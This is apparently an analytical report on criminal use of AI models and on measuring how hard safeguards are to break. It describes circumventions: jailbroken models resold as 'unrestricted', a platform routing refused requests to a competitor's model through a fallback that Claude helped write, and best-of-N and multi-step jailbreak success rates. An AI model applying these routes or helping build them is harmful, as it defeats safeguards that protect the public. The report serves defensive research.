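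Criminals also cheat each other. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold cheap "Claude" access but secretly gave customers a different model. It then stole the customers' real Claude credentials and sold them to other resellers.

Criminal forums also advertise "unrestricted" models. Xanthorox's sellers claimed to have an independent model, but Google Threat Intelligence Group found that the service relied on jailbroken commercial models and open-source software. The group describes Xanthorox as one of several such services. Nobody has published a count of how many "unrestricted" models are ordinary ones resold. These services let buyers use jailbroken models without knowing how to jailbreak them, though commercial developers can still cut off a service's access to their models.

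### Moving to another model

Some users respond to refusals by changing models. In May 2026, Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request involving a grant application for research that would alter the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain. The request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. Its developer had built a fallback that used a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days and later extended the fallback. Claude wrote much of the code for the fallback, which the developer had described as a remedy for excessive refusals.

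A researcher working on avian influenza used Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest models, for several weeks because the classifiers on its stronger models block high-risk work of this kind. Anthropic estimates that the models gave limited uplift, mostly clerical help with data and study design. It does not claim that the scientists in either case intended harm.

The Chinese developer Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cyber skills and gave up when the safeguards degraded its results. Its staff then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards weaker. This is the clearest published case of a user leaving a model because of its safeguards, since investigators saw the reason for the switch. But Zhipu still got answers from one of the best models available, so Fable's safeguards protected Anthropic's work better than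 they limited the spread of cyber skills.

Users who switch models don't always know which one is answering them. Anthropic found that two Chinese developers, Moonshot and DeepSeek, had secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 in ten days. Someone who left Claude for either developer's model could therefore still have received Claude's answers.

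### Did Fable's safeguards deter misuse?

Fable and Mythos do not appear in the hacking cases in Anthropic's report, or in any of its other misuse cases except one of illicit distillation. Deterrence is only one possible explanation for their absence.

Timing probably explains part of it. Anthropic discovered or banned the users in four of its five biology cases in May, the month before Fable 5 came out. Mythos was never open to the public, so its clean record reflects restricted access more than the strength of its safeguards against attack.

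Undetected misuse is harder to rule out. The platform behind the chikungunya application hid its content by using a service that stored no data. Hiding content should be harder on Fable, because Anthropic stores that model's traffic. But people investigate stored traffic only if it looks suspicious, and a task split carefully into smaller requests may not look suspicious.

Other Claude models were good enough for many purposes. None of the cyber operations in Anthropic's report depended on an entirely new technique. A reseller's customer used Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifiers didn't block it because the work aimed to weaken the virus.

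Zhipu's retreat is direct evidence of deterrence, but it may not generalise to other attackers. Distillation takes a huge number of good answers, so safeguards can ruin it by blocking or degrading a fraction of them, whereas an intruder may need only a few good answers. Anthropic could help separate the explanations by publishing how many of the accounts it banned for serious misuse had first tried Fable and been blocked. If most had never tried it, weaker models were probably sufficient or easier to reach.

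### The same request from a defender and an intruder

A security team checking whether its company's systems are vulnerable may ask a model for a working exploit in the same words an intruder might use. Sometimes the same person does both legitimate security work and intrusions. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate claimed to have collected legitimate bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the affiliate had also broken into and extorted.

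Reading such a request more carefully does not help, as a standard rule of probability shows:

odds of an intruder after reading = odds before reading × (p / q)

Here p is the chance that an intruder would write this request, and q is the chance that a defender would. If p equals q, the request doesn't change the odds that its writer is an intruder. Suppose one in a hundred people who ask for an exploit is an intruder. Refusing everyone then turns away 99 defenders for each intruder, while answering everyone helps every intruder. A classifier can do better only when something in the conversation is more likely to come from one group than the other.

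The same problem arises in biology, where knowing which genes let a virus evade the immune system helps both someone who wants to weaken the virus and someone who wants to make it more dangerous. Even an honest answer about a project's purpose may be wrong. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed their work was basic or defensive science.

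In two other cases, researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins that could become either medicines or weapons. The classifiers let most of this work through by design, because they are meant to keep novices from making known biological weapons. Anthropic concluded that classifiers alone cannot allow beneficial uses while preventing harmful ones, and that only programmes for trusted users can safely offer the most advanced biological capabilities.

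### Checking the person

Vetting users gives the developer information that the request itself lacks. If intruders passed a check one-tenth as often as defenders, about one in a thousand approved users in the example above would be an intruder, instead of one in a hundred. The developer could then answer far more defenders for each intruder it helped, though the intruders who passed would also get fuller answers.

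Developers can check users at different points. Anthropic may require proof of identity when it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail the check. This makes mass registration more expensive, but a verified name is little evidence of someone's intentions. For programmes such as Mythos access and OpenAI's Daybreak Blue, developers also consider the applicant's work or organisation. For biology, Anthropic wants to combine information about the account and institution with stored traffic, so that it can still detect misuse after approving someone.

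But an institution's name can mislead. The chikungunya application appeared to come from civilian scientists, but the work was to take place at a military research institute. The avian influenza researcher also had a credible institutional background. A strict programme would also turn away some honest people, such as independent researchers with no employer to vouch for them.

Vetting also makes approved accounts more valuable to thieves. GPT-6 Astra, for example, completes far more exploit tasks under Daybreak Blue than with ordinary access. A thief with a stolen session token can get into an account after the real user has passed every login check. According to Anthropic, criminals already try to reach restricted models through vendors, outside evaluators and trusted-access programmes. One Russian-speaking group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen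 ways to reach an unreleased Claude model. It never reached the model, but it stole working keys from an AI vendor that was one of Anthropic's customers. Developers therefore have to watch how approved accounts behave and protect the contractors who handle restricted models. These measures don't prevent vetting mistakes, and the extortionist who had earned genuine bug-bounty payments might have passed a check of professional experience.

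## Evidence from outside the AI companies

AI companies can see what criminals do with their models, but not what the same people do without them or how much their victims lose. Forum posts, complaints to the police and investigations of break-ins cover some of what the companies miss. But forums attract people willing to talk, victims seldom know how a scammer worked, and investigators can often establish how an attacker got in but not whether a model helped.

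### What criminals tell each other

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) draws on the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's archive of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. The researchers searched it for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "prompt" and kept 97,895 threads started between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and December 2025. They analysed 3,203 threads closely, and one of them read more than 20,000 others.

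Hughes and colleagues found a lot of interest in AI but little change in hacking. Forum members mostly used chatbots for ordinary programming, where they would once have searched the web for an error message. This saved time for people who could already program, but beginners often couldn't tell which part of the generated code had failed. For malware, members still relied on ready-made scripts, which forums sell or give away. The researchers found no credible account of anyone using a model to discover a new software flaw.

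AI made more difference to schemes that need large amounts of text or many fake accounts. Some members earn advertising money by filling websites with cheap articles and pushing them up Google's rankings, and now use models to write much of the text. Others sell AI-written e-books, often earning a few hundred dollars a week, or use chatbots and cloned voices in romance scams. These schemes haven't necessarily become more profitable. Members complained that chatbots and Google's AI summaries were taking visitors from their websites, so they had to publish more pages to earn the same amount. Some romance scammers believed they were losing victims to companionship chatbots.

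Hughes and colleagues later added threads up to July 2026 and analysed 575 of them. From January, large numbers of members began using Claude for programming, and AI-assisted code became normal on many forums. Beginners still complained that they couldn't produce anything useful. Many members announced a finished project, then complained that they couldn't make money from it.

These forums are open to anyone, so the study misses invite-only groups and people who work in private. Hughes and colleagues argue that a real breakthrough elsewhere would still have led to guides and tools for sale on the forums. This argument is weaker for AI than for earlier technologies, because criminals can use the same products as everyone else. When members asked for bots that could browse websites like a person, others usually told them to use the AI companies' own agents.

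Hughes and colleagues used an open-weight model to find threads about AI-assisted programming. These threads were longer and more detailed than the rest, but the researchers concluded that reading only these would have been "wholly misleading", because random samples showed that other uses were far more common. Threat reports have a similar selection bias.

*All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) also found little discussion of AI on another forum, Dread, a large discussion site on the dark web. Of 373,024 posts and comments made in nine fraud-related communities between February 2018 and January 2026, only 1,102 (0.30%) contained an AI term such as "ChatGPT", "LLM" or "deepfake". These mentions rose from 1.4 a month before ChatGPT's release to about 29 a month afterwards. The hacking community accounted for 62% of them, while the community on banks had three and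 the one on money laundering had five.

Sundriyal and colleagues write that AI "saturates" the communities where criminals share knowledge. That is an overstatement, since AI terms appeared in only about 1% of posts and comments even in the hacking community. But this count may understate use, because the search terms did not include "AI" on its own and people rarely discuss a tool they take for granted. In the Cambridge archive, threads about writing articles with AI peaked early and then declined, and Hughes and colleagues think this may be because the method had started to work well.

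### Safeguards as forum members see them

Forum posts are also some of the only evidence on safeguards that doesn't come from developers or testers. In 2023, members shared jailbreaks for mainstream chatbots with some success. From late 2024, they complained that working jailbreaks were hard to find and usually lasted a week or less. Many turned to open-weight models, where a jailbreak keeps working, but found them slower and less capable, as well as demanding to run. Some reported that DeepSeek refused less often than American models.

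Interest in the "unrestricted" chatbots advertised on forums also declined. Most threads about these products were speculation or requests for free access, and members rarely reported success. One seller shut down after admitting that the product was just an unrestricted chatbot that anyone could reproduce with a well-known jailbreak.

Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards add enough cost and trouble to hold back large-scale misuse by novices, although they don't stop motivated attackers. This is compatible with FAR.AI's low estimates of the cost of jailbreaking some models, because those estimates assume a ready-made toolkit, while most forum members wait for someone else to publish a jailbreak. The conclusion applies only to requests that a model would refuse, and much of the programming that members described was ordinary enough not to need a jailbreak.

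Hughes and colleagues also propose measuring safeguards from outside by tracking what criminals charge for things that models refuse to make. In 2023, one seller offered fake nude pictures of real women for $1 each. If that price rose, safeguards might be making the pictures harder to produce, but higher demand would also raise the price.

### What victims report

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center collects reports of online crime from the people and businesses affected, so it can count only crimes that victims notice and choose to report. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), the center received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion. AI came up in 22,364 of the complaints, or 2.2%. The table shows how the share of losses varied between crimes.

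| Type of crime | All reported losses | Losses where the complaint refers to AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8.65 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Employment fraud | $363 million | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
| Romance and confidence scams | $929 million | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Business email compromise | $3.05 billion | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $2.13 billion | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
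| Ransomware | $32 million | $0 | 0% |
| All complaints | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |

Investment fraud makes up 71% of the AI-related losses. The FBI describes scammers who use AI to hold thousands of different conversations at once, or who show victims fake videos of celebrities and chief executives. In business email compromise, a criminal poses as a manager or supplier to get a company to transfer money. A chatbot can write those emails too, but victims have little reason to suspect AI when an email is well written, which may be one reason so little of the money lost to this fraud is reported as AI-related.

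The average loss was about $40,000 in complaints that referred to AI and $21,000 in all complaints. Much of the difference arises because investment fraud, which is unusually costly, is more common among the AI-related complaints. Within investment fraud, the gap was proportionally smaller, with average losses of about $145,000 in AI-related complaints and $118,500 in all complaints. Even this gap doesn't show that AI makes scams more lucrative, since people who lose more may look harder into how they were scammed.

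The true share of crimes that involve AI could be far from 2.2%. If victims mention AI in one in ten cases where the criminal used it, and never otherwise, the true share is 22%. But if 2% of victims in the other cases also mention AI, perhaps because they wrongly suspect a deepfake or because the scam was a fake investment in an AI company, the true share is below 3%. The FBI says that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved, but it has no estimate of how often victims mention AI when the criminal didn't use it.

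The ransomware figure provides almost no evidence about attackers' use of AI. Only 16 ransomware complaints mentioned AI, and victims can see that their files are locked but not which tools the attackers used. The FBI also warns that its figures for ransomware losses are artificially low, because they usually leave out lost business and some victims report no amount.

These figures also can't show whether AI fraud is growing, because this was the first of the FBI's annual reports to have a section on it, according to CU Times' *New FBI Report Shows Internet Crimes Continued to Soar in 2025* (2026). HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports that total losses rose by 26% in 2025 and complaints rose from 859,532 to just over a million. AI may have contributed to the increase, but the recorded AI losses equal only about a fifth of the rise in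 total losses, and some of the AI fraud probably replaced fraud that criminals would have committed anyway.

Organisations report attackers' use of AI much more often than individuals do. ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* describes an IBM study of 602 organisations that suffered data breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. Attackers used AI in about one in four breaches, up 56% from the previous study. Companies have more resources to investigate, so they may recognise AI more reliably than fraud victims can. But an attacker's use of a chatbot leaves few traces on the victim's systems, and the rise could be partly because investigators now expect to find AI.

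### How break-ins begin

The American telecoms company Verizon publishes a yearly analysis of security incidents, using data from almost a hundred contributors, including investigation firms, police forces and insurance brokers. The analysis covers a wider range of incidents than any single company sees, but it misses break-ins that nobody discovered or shared with Verizon. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries between October 2024 and November 2025.

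Attackers got in by exploiting a software flaw in 31% of breaches, up from 20% in the previous report. They used phishing in 16% and stolen credentials in 13%. Stolen credentials had previously been the most common way in, but Security Point Break (2026) notes that their share fell partly because Verizon now counts pretexting separately. Pretexting, in which an attacker builds trust through an invented story, accounted for another 6% of breaches.

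The rise in exploited flaws is the change most likely to reflect AI, since models are good at turning a published flaw into a working attack. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), the press release for the report, says that attackers are using AI to do this in hours instead of months. However, defenders also slowed down. Organisations fully repaired only 26% of the critical flaws on a US government list, down from 38% a year earlier. The median repair took 43 days, up from 32, and the median organisation had 50% more of these flaws to fix.

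By a rough calculation, the extra flaws and slower patching could explain the whole rise without any help from AI. There were 50% more flaws and each stayed open about a third longer, so organisations' total exposure roughly doubled. If attackers exploited each exposed flaw at the same rate as before and other kinds of break-in stayed constant, breaches through flaws would double from 20 in every 100 breaches to 40 in every 120, or 33%, slightly more than the 31% Verizon found. But the government list contains only flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, so it may have grown partly because attackers were working faster.

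Ransomware's share of breaches also rose from 44% to 48%. But in Verizon's data, 69% of victims refused to pay, and the median payment fell from $150,000 to $139,875. AI may have helped attackers reach more victims, but it didn't noticeably help them get more money from each one.

### One set of accounts in two reports

Verizon also found that the median attacker sought AI help with 15 attack techniques. Guru and colleagues found a median of 16, but the two results come from overlapping data, so neither independently supports the other. Anthropic says it published some of the results from its study of 832 banned accounts in Verizon's report. According to *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, a blog post by the security writer jcmunera (2026), Verizon's analysis covers 793 Claude users against whom Anthropic took action between March 2025 and February 2026. Anthropic's own study covers one more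 month.

Verizon's collaboration with Anthropic added a useful comparison with existing malware. Where AI helped to develop malware or other tools, the median technique already appeared in 55 known malicious programs. Fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved techniques with at most one known example. Verizon therefore concludes that AI mainly helps attackers do familiar things faster and at a larger scale, and that existing defences can still detect them. Sceptics can cite this finding, but it depends on Anthropic's logs as much as the more alarming findings do.

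The two reports give different impressions partly because they emphasise different risk levels. Verizon's analysis put fewer than 1% of the users, or at most seven people, at high or critical risk. Anthropic emphasised that the share at medium risk or higher had risen from a third to more than half. If both used the same scale, almost all of that rise came from accounts moving from low to medium risk.

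Verizon's breach statistics, by contrast, come from its wider group of contributors and provide separate evidence about how attackers get in. The data end in November 2025, and Verizon acknowledges that they predate the latest models.

### Can everyone use AI if little has changed?

Google's Hultquist said in September 2026 that one could assume all threat actors were using AI, and added that "their operations have benefited", Woollacott reported. Hughes and colleagues, whose data end two months earlier, find no sign that AI has seriously disrupted hacking, and advise policymakers not to panic.

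They largely agree on use. By 2026, Hughes and colleagues were themselves describing AI-assisted programming as normal on many forums. The forum evidence supports Hultquist's claim if "adopted" means that most criminals have tried AI, or that many routinely use it for small tasks, but it can't establish that every criminal uses AI.

Verizon's figures on break-ins are also consistent with his view. A criminal who buys a stolen password can have a chatbot write the message that tricks the victim's colleagues, and one who exploits a known flaw can have an agent write the exploit. Google's report on exploit_agent describes AI attacking flaws that vendors had already repaired. The persistence of old methods is evidence that AI hasn't created new kinds of attack, but attackers could still be using it to carry out the old ones.

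Most criminals on the forums apparently don't depend on AI, because they had ready-made scripts, templates and image collections before ChatGPT and could go back to them. North Korea's fraudulent remote workers are a better example of dependence. Hultquist's second claim, that operations have benefited, falls between routine use and dependence. The benefit could be as small as saving an hour of programming or as large as breaking into ten more companies.

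Anthropic concludes that AI now lets less skilled attackers do work that once needed expertise, but Hughes and colleagues find that beginners get little from it. Anthropic counted attempts as well as successes, so its evidence may overstate what novices achieve. The forum posts that Hughes and colleagues studied may overrepresent failure, because people who get stuck ask for help and those who succeed have reasons to keep quiet. A better test would follow a group of beginners over time and compare what they managed with and without AI, but it would be hard to run on criminals.

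The sources also describe different people. Google tracks state services and organised gangs, which have the resources to build and repair systems of agents. Hughes and colleagues mostly see small-time offenders, for whom programming was rarely the main obstacle. The researchers point out that running a criminal business depends more on administration, advertising and getting the money out. AI could therefore help an intelligence service a great deal while barely changing what small-time offenders do on open forums.

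### Which crimes have changed

Some crimes have clearly grown or become less profitable, but the link to AI is usually weak. The FBI figures in the next table compare 2025 with 2024 for victims aged 60 and over.

| Crime | Measured or reported change | Evidence that AI caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | Losses up 92%, to $3.5 billion | Some victims mention AI, but there are no earlier figures |
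| Romance scams | Losses up 50%, to $584 million | Scammers use AI, with mixed results |
| Fake technical support | Losses up 6%, to $1.0 billion | Very few victims mention AI |
| Break-ins through software flaws | From 20% to 31% of breaches | Plausible, but slower repairs could explain it |
| Ransomware | From 44% to 48% of breaches, with lower payments | None measured |
| Spam websites | More pages, less income from each | Criminals say they use AI to write the pages |

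The cause is clearest for spam websites, because the people running them describe how AI changed their work. They publish more than before, but AI has also reduced their income by drawing readers away from search results. Hughes and colleagues didn't measure the total number of pages or the total income, so the size of the change is unknown.

Investment fraud has the largest losses and the highest share of AI-related complaints in the FBI's table. Both facts are consistent with AI helping scammers approach more people and win their trust. But the FBI attributes most cryptocurrency investment scams, which cost victims $7.2 billion in 2025, to organised groups in South East Asia that use trafficked people as forced labour. These groups could also have grown by recruiting more workers or finding easier ways to move money. If AI had simply made persuasion easier, losses from fake technical support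 should have risen too, but among older victims they hardly did.

Changes in reporting can also look like changes in crime. Phishing complaints from people over 60 rose eightfold in 2024, from 2,856 to 23,252, and a jump that large is probably due in part to changes in how victims report phishing or how the FBI classifies it. Complaints then doubled in 2025, which could reflect further changes of this kind rather than better AI-written messages.

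Changes in speed are harder to measure than changes in volume or income. Mandiant's investigation of the six-hour credential theft shows that some attackers can now work very quickly, but one case doesn't show how fast attackers typically work. Investigators could measure typical speed by recording, for every case they handle, how long after a flaw was published it was first used against a victim, and how long after the break-in the theft occurred. If both times fell sharply after capable agents became available, including for flaws that defenders repaired as quickly as before, AI would be the most likely explanation.

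## Measuring how hard a system is to break

Testers usually report what share of their attacks succeeded. A developer needs to know what an attacker could achieve with particular resources, such as a hundred attempts, a handful of accounts or a week of expert work. Estimating this from the success rate takes some probability theory and several assumptions, and the assumptions can change the estimate more than the measured rate does.

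### From one attempt to a hundred

Researchers use "attack success rate" for two measures that can differ enormously. Success per attempt is the chance, p, that a single try at a request gets a harmful answer. Success per request is the share of requests that get a harmful answer at least once within a stated number of tries.

Suppose every attempt has the same chance p and attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the odds of the next. The chance of failing k times in a row is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is:

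1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 1%, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding.

An average success rate of 1% per attempt gives 63% after 100 attempts only if every request is equally weak. If one request in ten succeeds 10% of the time and the rest never do, the average per attempt is still 1%. But after 100 attempts at each request, the attacker has almost certainly broken the weak tenth, so success per request is about 10%. Applying the formula to each request separately and then averaging the results gives the correct figure. Applying it to the average p overstates the danger whenever requests differ, because further attempts add little once a weak request has probably been broken.

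A test that tries each request once can't distinguish these two systems, since both yield about one success per hundred requests. The difference hardly matters to an attacker who would accept any of a hundred answers and asks for each one once. That attacker has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer from the evenly weak system and a 65% chance from the other. An attacker who needs one particular answer and tries a hundred times has a 63% chance on the evenly weak system but only about a 10% chance on the other.

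Attempts are seldom fully independent. A hundred rewordings of one trick may all fail for the same reason, while an attacker who learns from refusals does better on later attempts. A developer who bans accounts can also end the series early. If each failed attempt leads to a ban with probability b, the chance of succeeding before the ban is:

p / (p + (1 − p)b)

With p at 1% and b at 5%, this comes to 17%, no matter how long the attacker keeps trying. An attacker with five unconnected accounts would be back at 60%, so the protection depends heavily on how hard it is to open or buy another account.

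Published comparisons sometimes mix up the two kinds of success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise an earlier paper that scored its own attack at 89% and a rival at 31%. The paper's attack had 392 tries at each request, while the rival had one. With 392 tries, an attack that works 1% of the time succeeds on 98% of requests. In their own experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues varied how randomly two Llama 2 models chose their words. The success rate on a single try stayed near 20% at most settings, but the success rate within 49 tries rose with the randomness. Many requests became less likely to succeed on any one try, but others rose slightly above zero, so they could succeed within 49 tries.

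### Asking ten thousand times

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested how well repeating a harmful request works as an attack, without any jailbreak. For each of 313 requests, they took the single most likely answer from each of five small open-weight models, then drew 10,000 random answers from each model.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with a harmful answer, 10,000 answers each |
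|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Four of the models looked about equally safe when each request was tried once, but differed widely after 10,000 tries. The results also show that some requests are more likely than others to get a harmful answer. If Llama 3.1 had given a harmful answer to every request 1.6% of the time, 300 tries per request would have produced at least one harmful answer to nearly all of them.

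Some of these successes may be errors by the automated judge that Angell and colleagues used. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, human raters disagreed with the same judge on almost four in five of the answers it flagged. Errors add up over repeated attempts, so a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would report a false success on 63% of requests after 10,000 answers to each. The judge must have been more accurate than that on Olmo. Even if all the successes behind Olmo's 17.9% were false, it would have wrongly flagged only about one answer in 50,000, assuming its errors were spread evenly. But it may have made more mistakes on models that refuse less clearly, so the gaps between the models are less certain than they look.

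Drawing 10,000 answers to every request is too expensive for routine testing. Angell and colleagues need fewer answers because they use importance sampling, a standard method for estimating rare events. They alter a copy of the model so that it complies more often, sample from the copy, and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. Suppose the original complies once in 10,000 answers, the copy complies half the time, and every harmful answer has the same weight, 1/5,000. About 250 of 500 answers from the copy will be harmful, so the estimated rate is 250 × 1/5,000 ÷ 500, which is the correct one in 10,000. Sampling the original 500 times would have a 5% chance of finding at least one harmful answer.

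The method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but it requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers usually don't have. Angell and colleagues also found that ordinary rewording could change a request's probability by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording can be badly wrong for another. Changing the system prompt can similarly change the success rate of a fixed jailbreak.

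### Forecasting from smaller tests

A simpler method is to try each request 100 times, treat the observed share of successes as p, and use the formula to predict the result of 1,000 tries. This prediction tends to be too low because a request that fails all 100 times gets a p of zero, even though its real chance of success might be one in 500.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, instead assume that the requests' chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. They fit the curve to the counts of successes and failures. If S(n) is the share of requests broken after n tries, the forecast for a larger number, N, is:

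S(N) = 1 − (1 − S(n)) × (n/N)^a

The fitted number a describes how quickly the share of requests that have not yet succeeded shrinks with more tries. If 60% have succeeded after 100 tries and a is 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 tries is 84%.

Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 requests with three attacks, two models and two judges. Forecasts from 100 tries missed the true result at 1,000 tries by 1.7 percentage points on average, compared with 12.0 for the simple method. The worst forecast was about six points too low. They also reversed the calculation to estimate how many tries would break 95% of requests. For one attack on Llama 3.1 8B, the forecast was 466 tries and the real number was 484, but for another, the forecast was 382 and the real number was 320.

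Which attack worked better depended on the number of tries, so a developer who tested only single attempts would have prepared for the wrong one. On the first try against GPT-4.1 mini, an attack that randomly changes letters did worse than one by a specially trained model. The random attack was ahead by the fifteenth try, and after 1,000 tries it had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the trained model's attack.

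Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, use a similar beta model to predict rare risks and rare successes on hard problems. Such forecasts imply that the share of unbroken requests shrinks as a power law, as in the formula above. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examines why such laws appear in repeated sampling. The usual explanation is that each request's chance of staying unbroken falls exponentially with the number of tries, but a few requests that are very hard to break keep the average from falling as fast.

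*Escaping Alignment* disputes the power law because it finds fewer extremely hard requests than a beta distribution implies. If that is right, attacks succeed on the remaining requests faster at large budgets than the early results suggest, so extending the early curve makes the model look more resistant than it is. The alternative model, fitted to at most 100 tries, predicted results at 10,000. The two approaches should differ little over a tenfold extrapolation but more over a hundredfold one. Feng and colleagues report only a tenfold extrapolation in their main test.

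The fitted values in *Escaping Alignment* also show that the spread between requests matters as much as the average. A typical request succeeded on about 6% of tries on Llama 3.1 8B and 5% on Qwen2.5 3B, but requests varied much more in difficulty on Llama. For a request two standard deviations harder than typical, the fitted values imply a 14% chance of success within 100 tries on Llama and 79% on Qwen. These figures can't be used to rank the models by safety, because the experiment adjusted the attack's strength to each model. Most of the attacks also added noise inside the model, which a customer of a closed model can't do.

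Developers also face a different kind of scale, in which millions of people send different requests instead of one person repeating the same one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led by Anthropic, forecast the riskiest request in a large deployment from a small sample. They estimated each request's chance of producing dangerous chemical or biological information, took the ten highest, and converted each chance p to a score:

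−log(−log p)

On this scale, the highest scores rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests, so Jones and colleagues extended the line to forecast the risk at larger numbers of requests. When they used a sample of 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. If the forecast is one in 10,000, the true risk could easily be one in 1,000 or one in 100,000. Such forecasts are precise enough to warn a developer that a behaviour will probably appear after release, but not to establish that its risk will stay below a strict limit.

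The method assumes that later requests come from the same source as the sample and that attackers don't adapt. It therefore fits attacks by people who copy or vary known prompts better than attacks by an expert who studies the safeguards.

### When testers find nothing

Forecasts require attacks to have at least some measurable chance of success. A search for universal jailbreaks may find none, as Anthropic's bounty for the Fable 5 safeguards did after roughly 1,000 hours, but that result still puts a limit on how easy they are to find.

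Assume that testers discover universal jailbreaks at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of finding none in T hours is:

e^(−λT)

If testers find nothing in 1,000 hours, the upper bound on the discovery rate is 3 per 1,000 hours at 95% confidence. At that rate, they would have a 5% chance of finding nothing, and at higher rates the chance would be smaller. At the upper bound, an attacker with the same skill and 100 hours would succeed with probability 1 − e^(−0.3), or about 26%.

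The bounty found no universal jailbreaks, but it could not rule out a chance as high as 26% that an attacker would find one in 100 hours. The true chance could be zero. To lower the upper bound below 5%, testers would need about 5,800 hours without a discovery. The bound is weaker for a whole population of attackers. If 100 of them each spent 100 hours, the bounty's result would still be consistent with an average of 30 discoveries, and a single published discovery would be enough for everyone else to use.

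In real searches, the rate of discovery changes as people learn. One person's fortieth hour of work may be more productive than forty people's first hours. The average participant in Anthropic's 2025 challenge spent about 12 hours, far less than anyone who completed it, so thousands of short efforts can be weak evidence of what someone who persists could do. Participants also duplicate each other's work when they all start from the same published techniques. Both effects make the bound overstate the system's safety.

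The rate can also fall as a search uses up the easy ideas. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated attacker that splits a harmful task into steps and pursues them over a conversation with an AI agent. Qwen3-Next scored 35.1 out of 100 for how much of the harmful task it carried out on single prompts, 67.8 when the attacker could try up to five strategies, and 72.7 with up to ten, so the second five added relatively little.

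Talokar and colleagues use a method from medical statistics for studying how long patients survive. They record which strategy in the sequence is the first to succeed. If all ten fail, they record only that the agent lasted through ten, as a medical study does for a patient who is still alive when it ends. They then estimate the chance that the next strategy will succeed if all the previous ones have failed. This chance can rise or fall during the search.

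They also add up the cumulative share of requests broken after each strategy, which distinguishes early failures from late ones even when the final share is the same. Suppose half the requests sent to an agent are broken after ten strategies. The total is 5 if the first strategy broke all of those, but 0.5 if only the tenth worked.

The hours are uncertain as well. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper on an early version of its classifiers, Anthropic estimated them by dividing time into intervals of fixed length and counting a tester as active in any interval with at least one query. It chose the length that best matched the hours testers gave in a survey, and it acknowledges that people may overstate their hours. If a reported 1,000 hours were really 500, the upper bound for a 100-hour attacker would rise from 26% to 45%.

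### Hours, dollars and computing power

Expert hours are still the most natural unit for attacks that depend on skill. Money or computing power may limit other attackers.

| Unit | What it measures best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | Changes between versions under an identical test | Depends on the requests, the judge and the number of tries |
| Expert hours | Attacks that need skill and invention | Few trials, and people differ greatly |
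| Dollars | Attacks that someone can automate or buy | Prices change, and labour is often left out |
| Computing to reach 50% risk | Automated attacks of very different kinds | Ignores skill, and larger models use more computing per step |

A dollar figure can be a lower bound, just as the result of a search that finds nothing can be. The $14,000 that *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is a lower bound of this kind.

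*Risk Under Pressure*, published in June 2026, measures how hard a system is to break by the computing power an attack takes. Its main measure is the average number of operations an attacker has used per request by the time the attack has succeeded on half the requests. The experiments covered three kinds of automated attack: fixed templates, rewriting by a second model, and a gradient-based search that uses the target's internals. The attacker had at most ten steps per request.

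The most surprising results are for Tulu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model whose developers published a copy from each stage of training. The table shows how many trillions of computing operations are needed to reach 50% risk.

| Stage of training | Templates | Rewriting | Gradient-based search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.2 | 11.2 | 59.3 |
| After imitating example answers | 52.4 | Not reached | Not reached |
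| After learning which of two answers people prefer | 40.9 | 79.9 | 521.2 |
| After rewards for answers a program can check | 25.7 | 72.4 | 503.6 |

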